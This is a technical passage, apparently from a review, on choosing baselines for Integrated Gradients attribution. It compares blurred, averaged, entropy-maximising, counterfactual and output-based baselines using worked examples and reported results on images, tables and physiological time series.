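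Scores for different recordings are also hard to compare, because each recording has its own blurred baseline. A flat series of 12s has an output of 144, higher than the example's 104, but its blurred copy is identical, so all its scores are zero.

The width of the blur also matters. Suppose the example's pattern continues in both directions, and a narrow blur gives each reading a weight of 0.8 and each of its two neighbors 0.1. The baseline becomes 11.2, 8.8, 11.2, 8.8, which keeps 60% of the oscillation, and the total drops from 4 to 2.56. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) tried blurs of different sizes with a related method on images and found that the results differed notably, though not fundamentally. A very strong blur approaches a constant, which Haug and colleagues say is why their blurred and constant baselines performed almost identically.

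A blurred region can also carry meaning for a model. In the 2019 study of trained agents, researchers blurred one patch of an image at a time to see how the agents responded, and some agents treated the blurred patch as their target.

### Does Blur Integrated Gradients remove the baseline?

In 2020, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, presented a method that uses blur as a path. They say that their method, Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG), eliminates the need for a baseline parameter when the input is an image or a sound. For a series, it works like this:

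1. Blur the input by various amounts, from a maximum $\alpha_{\max}$ down to 0. Call the blurred value of reading $t$ $L_t(\alpha)$, so that $L_t(0)$ is the original reading.
2. Starting with the most blurred copy, compute the gradient of the model's output with respect to each blurred reading.
3. Reduce the blur by one step, and multiply each gradient by the resulting change in its reading.
4. Continue until the series is sharp, then add up the products for each reading.

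With very small steps, the score is

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_t = \int_{\alpha_{\max}}^{0} \frac{\partial F(L(\alpha))}{\partial L_t}\,\frac{\partial L_t(\alpha)}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

Plain IG fades in all details at the same rate, whereas Blur IG introduces broad shapes first and fine detail last. This order shows the scale at which a prediction emerges. Xu and colleagues found that a network recognized steel arch bridges from coarser features than it needed for Maltese dogs.

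Their main argument for this path is that blurring only removes structure. As the blur increases, peaks never get higher, troughs never get deeper, and no new ones appear. Fading a picture to black can deepen its troughs, and fading it to noise can create new peaks and troughs. They blame these new peaks and troughs for the spurious spots that IG highlighted in a photograph of a starfish when they used a noise baseline.

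To test whether the blur path is more natural, they looked at the last wrong label the network gave before it settled on the correct one. For lemons, this was most often "ping-pong ball" with Blur IG and "jackfruit" with IG. They measured the distance between the wrong and correct labels in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Over 100 classes, the average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a noise baseline, a modest advantage for Blur IG.

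The claim to eliminate the baseline is less convincing, because the path still has to begin at a heavily blurred copy of the input. The paper tells users to make $\alpha_{\max}$ large enough for that copy to be "information-less", which is much the same condition that the original IG paper sets for a baseline. By completeness, the scores sum to the model's output for the input minus its output for the blurred copy.

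In the example, Blur IG gives the same scores as plain IG with a baseline of 10, for any model. Apart from effects at the ends of the series, blurring an oscillation with a single frequency makes it smaller without changing its shape. As the blur decreases, the readings go from a flat 10 to 10 ± 1, then 10 ± 1.5, and finally 10 ± 2, which all lie on the straight line from the baseline to the input. The two methods differ only if the input contains several frequencies, because the fast ones then appear later than the slow ones.

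Blurring also requires a choice about the ends of the series, where readings have neighbors on only one side and the software has to fill in the missing values. If it mirrors the series, heavy blur produces a flat line at the mean. If it fills in zeros, heavy enough blur pulls the whole series toward zero, and the attributions again include credit for the level. A user of Blur IG may therefore be choosing between a mean and a zero baseline without realizing it.

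The blurred endpoint may also belong to a class that the model recognizes. Xu and colleagues gradually blurred a violin recording, and the network's prediction changed from violin to synthesizer, singing bowl, sine wave and finally silence. Silence is a sensible reference for a violin, but if the network had labeled the original recording as silence, the blurred copy would probably get the same label, and there would be almost nothing to attribute.

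Blur IG, like a blurred baseline, gives more attribution to detail. At each step, the change in a reading is proportional to the curvature of the blurred series at that point, so flat and steadily sloping stretches contribute nothing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a bias toward shape and contrast it with plain IG's bias toward color.

### How much the choice matters on images

The May 2026 baseline comparison in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* used ImageNet photographs and the ResNet18 classifier. Its accuracy score, DiffID, combines two tests. One adds pixels to an image in order of their attributions and tracks the network's confidence, and the other removes them in the same order. A good ranking should make confidence rise quickly in the first test and fall quickly in the second. DiffID subtracts the second result from the first, so a higher score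 is better.

| Method | Zero (black) | Mean color | Blurred copy | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Switching from a black baseline to a blurred one nearly doubles IG's score. In the paper's main comparison, on the same dataset and network, Blur IG scored 0.312 and IG with a black baseline scored 0.159. IG with a blurred baseline comes close to Blur IG's score without following a blur path, so most of Blur IG's advantage here seems to come from its starting point. The results of the two experiments are only roughly comparable, since they may have used different images and amounts of blur.

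The other two methods in the table change the path. Guided IG first moves the pixels with the smallest gradients. Spectral IG, the paper's own method, uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the input and the baseline into simple patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. The path adds the largest patterns first, which in photographs tend to be the broad shapes, and finer detail later. A setting controls how much the patterns overlap along the path, and if they all enter together, the method reduces to plain IG.

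Spectral IG still needs a baseline, which also determines the patterns. It does best with zero and worst with blur, the reverse of the ranking for IG. Guided IG does best with the mean. The best baseline therefore depends on the path, even for a single network and dataset.

Results also differ between networks. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compares Blur IG with plain IG, using a black baseline for plain IG. Blur IG did worse on all three of the paper's pixel-ranking tests for the ResNet101 network, but better on all three for MobileNetV4. The paper also tests twelve baselines with its own variant of IG. Constant baselines gave results close to those for zero, while other kinds differed more.

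*Visual-TCAV* (2024) found that IG depended less on the baseline when applied to a network's internal layers instead of the input pixels. The images ranked in largely the same order with zero, mean and noise baselines. Zero may be a more natural choice for internal layers, because many internal units output zero when the pattern they respond to is absent.

These measurements all come from images, and a small experiment in the Spectral IG paper suggests they may not hold for text. Across four combinations of language model and movie-review dataset, plain IG scored higher than Blur IG in all four and higher than Spectral IG with its usual setting in three. Neighboring pixels often belong to the same object, but neighboring words can have unrelated meanings, so blurring a sentence doesn't produce a coarser version of it. Many sensor signals are more like photographs in this respect, but the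 paper didn't test any.

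## Do averaged or learned baselines remove the choice?

Zero, noise and blur baselines all require the user to decide what an absent feature looks like. Researchers have tried to avoid this choice in two ways. Some use many real inputs as baselines and average the scores, so that no single baseline matters much. Others compute a baseline from the model, usually by searching for an input that leaves its prediction undecided.

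### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced the best-known averaging method, expected gradients. It replaces the single baseline with a distribution $D$ of baselines, usually the training data. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

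The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over baselines $x'$ drawn from $D$ and positions $\alpha$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging over $\alpha$ gives the IG score for one baseline, and averaging over $x'$ then gives the mean IG score for all of them. In practice, the user estimates both averages at once:

1. Pick a random training example $x'$ and a random $\alpha$.
2. Compute the gradient at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$.
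3. Multiply each entry of the gradient by $x_i - x'_i$.
4. Repeat this $k$ times and average the results.

Each repetition needs only one gradient, so expected gradients doesn't have to finish the path from one baseline before moving to the next. The estimate is noisier, though. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that expected gradients converges more slowly than plain IG for the same number of samples.

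For any one baseline, the IG scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. Averaging both sides over the baselines gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[F(x')\big].$$

The scores therefore add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baselines. With a finite number of draws, this holds only approximately.

Erion and colleagues wanted to compute attributions quickly enough to use them during training, for example to penalize a model when neighboring pixels get very different scores. One draw per example was enough, because the noise averages out over many training steps. They also compared expected gradients with IG in 18 tests on synthetic data, and expected gradients did better in 17. Most of the margins were small, such as 3.731 against 3.667 in a test where plain gradients scored 0.096. Their p-value of 0.00007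 is the probability of getting at least 17 heads in 18 fair coin tosses. That calculation assumes the tests are independent, but they are variations on the same few procedures, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

Erion and colleagues' method replaces the choice of a baseline point with the choice of a distribution $D$, although they say it eliminates a choice that IG requires. If $D$ is Gaussian noise around the input, the method becomes very similar to SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Merrick and Taly's loan example showed that explanations can differ even when both baseline distributions are groups of real applicants.

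In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) chose the baseline distribution to fit a question in particle physics. They simulated about a million proton collisions and trained a network to separate "signal" events, which produce a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks, from ten kinds of background event that known physics produces. The features include momenta, masses and angles. A zero baseline makes little sense for them because some can never be zero and an angle of zero is a particular direction.

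As an alternative, they drew about 20 events from each background process, ran IG from these 200 baselines to 5,000 signal events, and averaged the scores. They did this once with equal weights for all ten processes and once with weights proportional to how often each process occurs.

All three baselines ranked the event's summed transverse momentum first. The zero baseline left the lepton's momentum and the missing energy out of its top ranks, although physicists expect both to be high in signal events. Bardhan and colleagues then retrained the network on only the top $k$ features from each ranking. Networks retrained on features from either averaged baseline were more accurate than those retrained on features from the zero baseline until $k$ reached about 15. This shows that the averaged baselines' top features were more useful for the task, but it doesn't quite show that the original network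 relied on them.

The two averaged baselines also produced different rankings. The masses of the reconstructed jets hardly help to separate signal from background, yet they ranked in the top five with equal weights, as they did with the zero baseline. With realistic weights, they ranked much lower. The choice of weights therefore matters even after the user has decided to average background events.

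### Averaging series that are out of step

Training series often start at arbitrary moments. A ten-second heart recording, for example, can begin at any point in a heartbeat. Averaging over such series distorts periodic signals.

We return to the series 12, 8, 12, 8 and the model that outputs the average squared reading. We assume that half the training series are identical to this one and the other half are this series shifted by one step.

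| Baseline | Baseline readings | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series in step with the input | 12, 8, 12, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Series out of step | 8, 12, 8, 12 | 20, −20, 20, −20 | 0 |
| Expected gradients | both of the above | 10, −10, 10, −10 | 0 |
| Average of the training series | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 11, −9, 11, −9 | 4 |

Averaging the training series before running IG cancels the oscillation, which gives the same flat baseline and scores as strong blur. Expected gradients instead runs IG with each training series as the baseline and then averages the scores. The model outputs 104 for the input and for every training series, so the scores sum to zero. The oscillation gets no credit overall because every baseline also contains it. The scores only show where the input is high or low relative to the training series.

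For a linear model, expected gradients gives $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i])$, which is the IG score with the average input as the baseline. If the series are randomly timed, that average is a flat line. A reading equal to the average still gets a score of zero, so averaging doesn't always prevent IG from ignoring readings that match the baseline.

A user could line up the recordings before averaging them, so that each one starts at the same point in a heartbeat. The average would then keep the shape of a normal beat, and the scores would mostly reflect departures from it. A cardiologist may want this, but lining up the recordings is another choice about what the baseline should contain.

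Even if every baseline is a real recording, the path from baseline to input can still pass through signals unlike anything in the network's training data, and integrated gradients uses the gradients at those signals. The midpoint between 8, 12, 8, 12 and 12, 8, 12, 8 is a flat line of 10s. The midpoint between two heart recordings whose beats fall at different times has both sets of beats at half their height.

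### Baselines that leave the model undecided

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, defines absence through the model's output instead of the data. A black image may look uninformative to a person, but it is very informative to a classifier that separates black images from white ones. Tan's baseline is the input for which the model is least decided among its classes:

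$$x' = \arg\max_{z}\, H\big(p(z)\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c.$$

Here $p_c(z)$ is the model's predicted probability of class $c$ for the input $z$. The entropy $H$ is largest when all classes are equally likely. An optimizer starts with some input and repeatedly changes it to increase $H$. The result can serve as the baseline for all the model's predictions, and unlike a blurred copy, it contains no information from the input being explained.

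Tan tested the idea on artificial tables in which only certain features determined the label, so the right attributions were known. IG's attributions were closest to these when the baseline value was near the entropy peak. For handwritten digits, the right attributions are unknown, so Tan used a vote among several attribution methods instead. The best baseline nearly coincided with the entropy peak for two networks. For two others, whose peaks were far from zero, the best baseline shifted in the same direction as the peak but matched it less closely.

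Tan gave every feature in the baseline the same value to keep these searches manageable. The results therefore support using a well-chosen constant baseline, but provide little evidence about baselines whose features the optimizer can change separately.

That freedom matters because many different inputs can produce a neutral prediction. Suppose a classifier detects fever using the model that adds three temperature readings, and is undecided when the sum is exactly 111. Every baseline that sums to 111 then gives a prediction with maximum entropy. But for the patient with readings of 36, 39 and 37, which sum to 112, these baselines can produce very different scores for the sum.

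| Neutral baseline | Baseline readings | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal temperature throughout | 37, 37, 37 | −1, 2, 0 |
| Patient's readings with only the third changed | 36, 39, 36 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Closest neutral point to the patient | 35⅔, 38⅔, 36⅔ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

Only the first baseline singles out the fever. Tan's objective gives all three the same score, so which baseline the optimizer finds depends on its starting point and update steps.

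The optimizer may also find an input that is neutral only because it exploits a quirk of the network, like the altered microscope photograph that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about in 2017. Such inputs are called adversarial examples, and following gradients toward a chosen output is a standard way to make them. Any faint pattern the optimizer adds to the baseline becomes part of $x_i - x'_i$ and therefore affects the scores. Tan argues that an optimized baseline respects correlations between features because the trained model has learned the data distribution. But adversarial examples fool trained models too, so this argument doesn't rule out an adversarial baseline.

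One solution is to pick the baseline first and then train the model to give a neutral prediction for it. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) does this for a network that sorts molecules into two classes. The baseline is a molecule whose features are all zero. Each batch of 99 training examples contained 33 real molecules, 33 copies of the baseline labeled 1 and 33 copies labeled 0. The contradictory labels taught the network to predict 0.5 for the baseline.

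This makes the baseline neutral and familiar to the network. But someone still had to choose zeros, and the method can't explain an existing model without retraining it. Two thirds of the training examples were artificial, which could also change how the network treats real molecules.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* keeps the model fixed and adds conditions to neutrality. The baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where a two-class model gives each class a probability of 0.5. It should also lie within the training data's distribution and be the closest such point to the input. An earlier neutral-output method, from *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, could find boundary points only for a single-layer network. The newer search works for deeper ones:

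1. Start from an input and check which class the model currently favors.
2. Pick a random training example from the other class and move toward it, taking smaller steps as the prediction approaches 0.5.
3. Repeat until the prediction is close enough to 0.5.
4. Run the search many times and choose the boundary point nearest to the input.

Moving toward real examples helps keep the search in regions with training data, so it is less likely to end at an adversarial pattern. However, the closest-point condition has a drawback. In the paper's examples, the nearest baseline gave only positive scores, while distant baselines gave both positive and negative scores. The paper presents the all-positive scores as an advantage.

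A linear model shows where they come from. The shortest route to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so $x_i - x'_i = c\,w_i$ for some number $c$, and the score is $c\,w_i^2$. For an input on the positive side of the boundary, $c$ is positive, so no score can be negative. Each feature's share of the total is $w_i^2 / \sum_j w_j^2$, which is the same for every input. In the temperature example, each reading gets a third of the credit whether or not it shows a fever, because the shares depend only on the model's weights. To recover information about direction, the paper recommends examining the average gradient and the distance from the baseline separately.

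The experiments used only synthetic data: clusters and a spiral in two dimensions, a table with three features, and simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features mattered. In two dimensions, the search found the same boundary as an exact method. The comparison of good and bad baselines used a few selected inputs, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show how often a good baseline improves an explanation.

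### Counterfactual baselines

A counterfactual baseline is deliberately not neutral. It is a realistic input that resembles the original but that the model classifies differently. With this baseline, IG explains why the model chose one class over the other. Geiger and colleagues recommend a baseline of this kind, the healthy version of a diseased recording.

Shih, Tien and Karnin's GANMEX (2020) creates counterfactuals with a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The training includes the classifier being explained, so the generator learns to turn an input into the closest realistic example of a chosen class. IG2, by Zhuo and Ge (2024), works without a generator. Martino and Tschiatschek describe it as building the baseline and the path together, by changing the input step by step to match the network's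 internal representation of a counterfactual example.

Counterfactuals replace a vague idea of absence with a specific comparison, but the user still has to choose the other class, a measure of closeness, and either a generator or a reference example.

A baseline close to the input can also hide relevant features. Suppose a model detects a disease only when a recording contains two unusual heartbeats. Removing either one changes the prediction to healthy, so the closest counterfactual removes just one. The other beat is the same in the baseline and the input, so IG gives it a score of zero even though the prediction depends on both. A small difference in the beats' size may determine which one gets the credit.

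### Averaging over neutral inputs

*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) accepts that many inputs are neutral and averages over the realistic ones. The neutral prediction, $f_0$, is what someone would predict without knowing anything about the case. This is the average outcome for a model that predicts a quantity, and the frequency of each class for a classifier. If 90% of patients are healthy, the neutral prediction is a 90% probability of being healthy, whereas Tan's would be 50%.

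Writing $\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x')$ for the IG score with baseline $x'$, Hentschel's score is

$$\mathrm{CIG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x; X') \,\big|\, F(X') = f_0\big],$$

where $X'$ is a random input from the data. Few training examples have a prediction of exactly $f_0$, so the method works with approximate matches:

1. Compute each training example's gap from neutral, $r = F(x') - f_0$.
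2. Give it the weight $\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(r/\tau)^2\big)$, which is largest for small gaps. Hentschel suggests setting the width $\tau$ to a low percentile of the gaps' sizes, such as the fifth.
3. Adjust the weights slightly so that the weighted average prediction equals $f_0$.
4. Average the IG scores using these weights.

The scores sum to $F(x) - f_0$. In the temperature example, if each reading averages 37 across patients with a neutral sum, the scores are the same as with the normal-temperature baseline.

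If $f_0$ is a model's average prediction, expected gradients has the same total as Hentschel's method but can divide it differently between features. Hentschel shows this with $F(x) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where both features follow a standard normal distribution and $f_0 = 2$. Averaged over a million inputs, expected gradients gave both features a score of 0, while Hentschel's method gave 0.44 to $x_1$ and −0.44 to $x_2$. The score for $x_2$ is negative because the neutral inputs used as baselines tend to have a higher $x_2$ than a typical input. With the average input as the baseline, the average scores were 1.00 for $x_1$ and 0.00 for $x_2$. Their total differs because the model's output at the average input is 1, not 2.

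The differences were subtler on real data. For a network that recognizes small images of digits, expected gradients and Hentschel's method gave average pixel importances with a correlation of 0.989, but they agreed on the most important pixel in only about 55% of images. For a model of house prices, the correlation was 0.996, but the most important feature still changed for roughly 17–20% of houses when Hentschel switched to expected gradients or a mean baseline. Reporting only average importance could easily hide these differences.

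Hentschel's method also needed fewer baselines. With a reduced set, it explained 1,000 house prices in 1.5 seconds, while expected gradients took 18.7 seconds with 1,000 baselines.

Hentschel says that the method removes much of the analyst's discretion, and a fixed rule does make it harder to pick a baseline because it gives a convenient answer. But the analyst still chooses the dataset, the width $\tau$ and what counts as neutral. In Hentschel's example of predicting a girl's adult height, the natural comparison may be the average for girls rather than for all children.

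Confident classifiers also make neutral baselines hard to find. The digit network was right 98.1% of the time, so it was probably undecided among the ten digits on only a few images. The weights can still produce a neutral average by mixing images that the network confidently assigns to different digits, but then most of the individual baselines are not neutral.

### Moving the reference to the output

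Martino and Tschiatschek's FRInGe uses a uniform prediction as its reference instead of an input. It finds a path to that prediction as follows:

1. Compute the model's class probabilities for the input.
2. Take the square root of each probability. The squares of these numbers sum to 1, so any set of class probabilities becomes a point on a sphere. The route to the reference is the shortest arc between the two points.
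3. Divide the arc into waypoints and change the input in small steps so that the model's prediction follows them.
4. At each step, multiply the gradients by the changes in the features. Add up the products and reverse their signs, so that the scores run from the final input to the original one.

For example, with two classes and a starting prediction of 99%, the prediction halfway along the arc is about 82%, compared with 74.5% halfway along a straight line. The arc is the shortest path under the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The method is named after this distance.

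The procedure still ends at a particular input, which acts as the baseline. By completeness, the scores sum to the original output minus the output at that endpoint, apart from numerical error, even if the search stops before the prediction becomes uniform. Martino and Tschiatschek found that limiting how far each step could move the input usually made the sum more accurate but left the final prediction further from uniform.

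The 2017 warning about adversarial baselines also applies to FRInGe, so Martino and Tschiatschek penalize rough changes to the image. Without these penalties, the input developed speckles along the path, and the method did worse on most of their tests. A neutral output wasn't enough to produce a good path, so the method also needed the assumption about what images look like that the penalties add.

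The FRInGe paper compares the method with ten others on six image classifiers. One test adds pixels in order of importance and checks whether the sizes of the scores match the changes in the network's confidence. FRInGe had the best average on five of the six networks. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.597, compared with 0.577 for Blur IG and 0.443 for plain IG. On a simpler version that mainly tests the order of the pixels, Blur IG scored 0.563 and FRInGe 0.492, though Blur IG may have benefited because the test uses blurred pixels. Plain IG's scores were more stable than FRInGe's under small changes to the input on four of the six networks.

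### Evidence from tables and sequences

Haug and colleagues compared six baselines across four attribution methods, including IG, and five tabular datasets. The datasets had between 11 and 561 features and covered defendants, emails, card payments, communities and physical activity. In each test, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured how much the classifier's performance fell.

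No baseline was best everywhere. On average, a constant, a blurred copy of the input, Gaussian noise around the input and an average of training rows gave similar results, and all did better than uniform noise and the maximum-distance baseline. Uniform noise was among the best baselines in a similar test on 1,000 photographs in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, so a ranking from one kind of data may not hold for another.

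Haug and colleagues found no clear advantage in using the average of training rows as a baseline instead of a constant. They had standardized the continuous features first, which probably made the two baselines almost the same.

Their activity table came from motion sensors worn at the waist, which makes it the closest of the five to a time series. But they treated its 561 features as unordered, and even shuffled them 1,000 times when computing the blurred baseline. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a baseline should treat time.

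The papers that introduced the other methods include few tests on sequences. Erion and colleagues used images, gene measurements and health records. Tan used artificial tables and small images, and Hentschel used a formula, digits and house prices. Martino and Tschiatschek tested only photographs and caution that other data would need different penalties and separate validation. Work on counterfactual baselines has come closer to covering sequences. Geiger and colleagues discuss these baselines for pressure recordings, and Zhuo and Ge included short written questions in their tests of IG2.

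Most of these methods don't suit text well. An optimized or averaged embedding may not correspond to any word. Expected gradients also pairs sentences by position, so the fifth word of one sentence becomes the baseline for the fifth word of another, whatever their roles. In time series, a neutral prediction doesn't constrain when events happen, so two equally neutral recordings can peak at different times. Jang and colleagues' TIMING addresses time more directly, with random masking along the series.

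## How much does the baseline change what is reported on time series?

The choice of baseline can affect the size of the scores, the ranking of channels or time steps, or the conclusion a researcher draws from them. Jang and colleagues note that zero is the usual choice. To isolate the baseline's effect, researchers have to keep the model and inputs fixed and change only the baseline, but few studies of time series do this. The studies that come closest use data from pressure sensors on a wing, brain recordings, and pressure recordings from the oesophagus.

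### Pressure sensors on a wing

Franz and colleagues ran IG with zeros, with recordings minus their sensor averages, and with the averages alone. They did this for two networks, one for each wing angle (0° and 8°).

Sensors around the leading edge, the front of the wing, received the most credit with every baseline, but the exact ranking changed. For one recording from an undamaged beam, sensors 14, 15 and 16 ranked highest with the zero baseline, and sensors 13, 16 and 17 ranked highest with the averages.

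The agreement about the leading edge is weaker evidence than it looks. With each of these baselines, integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by a measure of the signal's size: the reading itself, its average or its fluctuation. Franz and colleagues suggest that sensors near the trailing edge may have scored low with the second baseline partly because their averages are small. If the leading-edge sensors also fluctuate the most, all three baselines would give them higher scores even if the gradients were equal everywhere.

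The timing of the credit changed more. With the zero baseline and the 0° network, sensors 15 and 16 showed three bursts of mostly positive credit, and sensor 14 showed four mostly negative ones. Using the recordings with their averages removed as the baseline produced the same bursts. With that baseline, $x - x'$ is constant over time for each sensor, so the bursts must come from the gradients. With the averages as the baseline, the credit fell on isolated time steps instead of in bursts. The sensors took 100 readings a second, and Franz and colleagues argue that physical events slower than 50 Hz should last for several readings, so they blame the scatter on the baseline. The scatter could arise because $x - x'$ is now the signal's fluctuation around its average, which changes sign whenever the signal crosses that average.

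The choice of baseline also changed the interpretation. The researchers inferred from the bursts that the 0° network responds to recurring patterns over time rather than to simple averages. The small scores from the third baseline hinted that variation over time contributes little, which is nearly the opposite. Someone who had run only one of these baselines could have published either account, depending on which baseline they used.

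To resolve the question without relying on IG, Franz and colleagues retrained the network on recordings with the sensor averages removed. It reached only 47.4% accuracy at one angle and 34.8% at the other, far below the network they trained on the averages alone. They concluded that differences in level between sensors matter most and that timing is secondary. Retraining shows what information the data contain, not what the original network used, but the original network's results on the averages alone also support their conclusion.

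The recordings start at different points in the beam's vibration, so the researchers could not average the maps over time. Their findings about timing therefore come from a small set of randomly chosen recordings, while the sensor totals cover more than 1,000 recordings at each angle.

### Brain recordings

The depression study, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, reports much less change. It used EEG recordings from 140 people, half of them with major depression. An InceptionTime network classified 91.4% of the participants correctly from two-second windows of data from 19 electrodes, with 400 readings per electrode in each window. The researchers ran IG with 100 steps on 4,000 windows and ranked the electrodes by importance.

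They compared the rankings from different baselines with two measures. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree on the order of each pair of channels, from −1 (every pair reversed) to 1 (every pair in the same order). The Jaccard index compares the top of the rankings by dividing the number of channels on both lists by the number on at least one, so two top-five lists with four channels in common score 4/6, or 0.67.

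The paper describes tau as "consistently high" across the five rounds of cross-validation and says that the Jaccard index varied relatively little, but it gives the values only in a chart. A Jaccard index that varies little can still be low, so this doesn't establish that the top channels matched.

The paper is also unclear about which baselines the rankings were stable under. The methods section names zeros and Gaussian noise, but the results section names zeros and "subject-specific local baselines", which the paper doesn't define. Whichever alternative to zeros the researchers used, it may have been close to zero. They standardized each channel, so zero is the training mean, and the noise scatters around it. If a subject-specific baseline was the participant's own average, it would also lie near zero, because a filter had already removed everything slower than 0.1 Hz, including constant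 offsets.

The study averaged the absolute values of the scores over each window, which hides changes in timing and sign. Suppose one baseline gives a channel the scores 4, 0, 0, 0 and another gives it 0, 0, −4, 0. The average absolute score is 1 both times, although the credit has moved to a different moment and changed sign. The researchers looked at timing in a preliminary analysis, but the patterns were unstable across participants and rounds, so they concentrated on channels and frequencies. The reported stability therefore applies to which electrodes matter and not to when they matter.

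Another result from the same study hints that a larger change of baseline might have mattered more. The researchers also ran DeepSHAP, a method based on Shapley values, with 40 random training windows as its reference. IG's ranking agreed closely with that of Grad-CAM, a method that reads importance from a network's internal layers (tau of 0.93). DeepSHAP's ranking agreed much less with those of the other methods (tau of 0.36–0.44), so it ordered about 30% of the channel pairs differently.

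The paper attributes this to the methods' different assumptions. But Mamalakis and colleagues found that IG and Deep SHAP gave almost identical results on their climate network whenever both used the same baseline. They warn that researchers who compare methods using different baselines can mistake an effect of the baseline for an effect of the method. That may have happened with the brain recordings, though the climate task was nearly linear, which makes the two methods more likely to agree.

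### Pressure recordings from the oesophagus

Geiger and colleagues made the most tightly controlled comparison, changing the baseline while keeping the classifier, the recordings and the IG formula fixed. They treated each recording as an image and compared the attributions with regions marked as diseased. The area under the precision–recall curve measures how well ranking pixels by attribution picks out the marked region, where 1 is perfect.

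| Baseline | Precision–recall area | Attribution outside the marked region |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.09 | 92% |
| Blurred copy | 0.12 | 89% |
| All ones | 0.15 | 88% |
| One random healthy recording | 0.18 | 83% |
| All zeros | 0.19 | 85% |
| Expected gradients, 50 training recordings | 0.22 | 83% |
| Healthy version made by a diffusion model | 0.23 | 75% |
| Healthy version made by an autoencoder | 0.32 | 72% |

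Changing the baseline moved the highlighted regions as well as changing the size of the scores. A baseline of zeros did better than blur, noise or ones, even though low pressure is itself a sign of disease in these recordings. Even with the best baseline, nearly three quarters of the attribution fell outside the marked region.

The healthy versions have a built-in advantage on this test because they are meant to differ from the original mainly where the disease is, and IG can assign attribution only where the baseline and the input differ. To check how much this difference alone could explain, Geiger and colleagues used it as the attribution map, without gradients. For the autoencoder's versions, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.33, about the same as with IG. But 87% of this map lay outside the marked region, compared with 72% for IG, so the gradients removed a good deal of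 irrelevant attribution.

An attribution's overlap with the marked region also isn't the same as its accuracy about what the classifier used. If the classifier relied on something outside that region, a correct attribution would score badly.

### A resting heartbeat as the baseline

Some findings depend on a single baseline that researchers chose for a medical reason. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) recorded electrocardiograms from 54 people during seven activities, from sitting to running. Their network identified the activity with 98.5% accuracy. They used a recording made while sitting as the baseline. They rejected a zero baseline because no heart produces an all-zero recording and because cardiologists judge changes against a resting one.

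The two recordings may start at different points in a heartbeat, so the method first lines them up with a procedure called circular cross-correlation:

1. Estimate the length $L$ of one resting heartbeat, in samples.
2. Shift the resting recording by $p$ samples, moving whatever falls off one end to the other.
3. Multiply each shifted sample $b^{(p)}_k$ by the matching sample $t_k$ of the recording under study, and add up the products.
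4. Repeat this for every shift within one heartbeat and keep the one with the largest sum, ignoring its sign:

$$s = \arg\max_{0 \le p < L}\left|\sum_k t_k\, b^{(p)}_k\right|.$$

A normal heartbeat on such a recording has a small bump (the P wave), a tall, narrow spike (the QRS complex) and a broader bump (the T wave). Getnet and colleagues split the interval between spikes into four equal parts and added up the scores in each. The parts around the T and P waves almost always scored higher than the parts next to the QRS complex. Their explanation is that exercise alters the T and P waves but hardly affects the QRS complex, so the gradients there are small.

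The IG formula suggests another explanation. Suppose the spike has a height of 10 both at rest and during exercise, while the T wave grows from 3 to 5, and suppose the model adds up the readings, so every gradient is 1. With the resting beat as the baseline, the spike scores 0 and the T wave scores 2, but with a zero baseline they score 10 and 5, which reverses their ranking even though the gradients are the same.

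The alignment strengthens this effect. For any shift,

$$\sum_k \big(t_k - b^{(p)}_k\big)^2 = \sum_k t_k^2 + \sum_k \big(b^{(p)}_k\big)^2 - 2\sum_k t_k\, b^{(p)}_k.$$

Shifting the resting recording doesn't change the first two sums on the right, so when the last sum is positive, the chosen shift brings the baseline as close to the input as possible. The spikes are the tallest part of the signal and contribute most to that sum, so the procedure tends to align them, which makes $x - x'$ small there. Samples that resemble the resting beat therefore score low whatever the network does with them. This is an inference from the formula, and the paper includes no comparison with a zero baseline that could test it.

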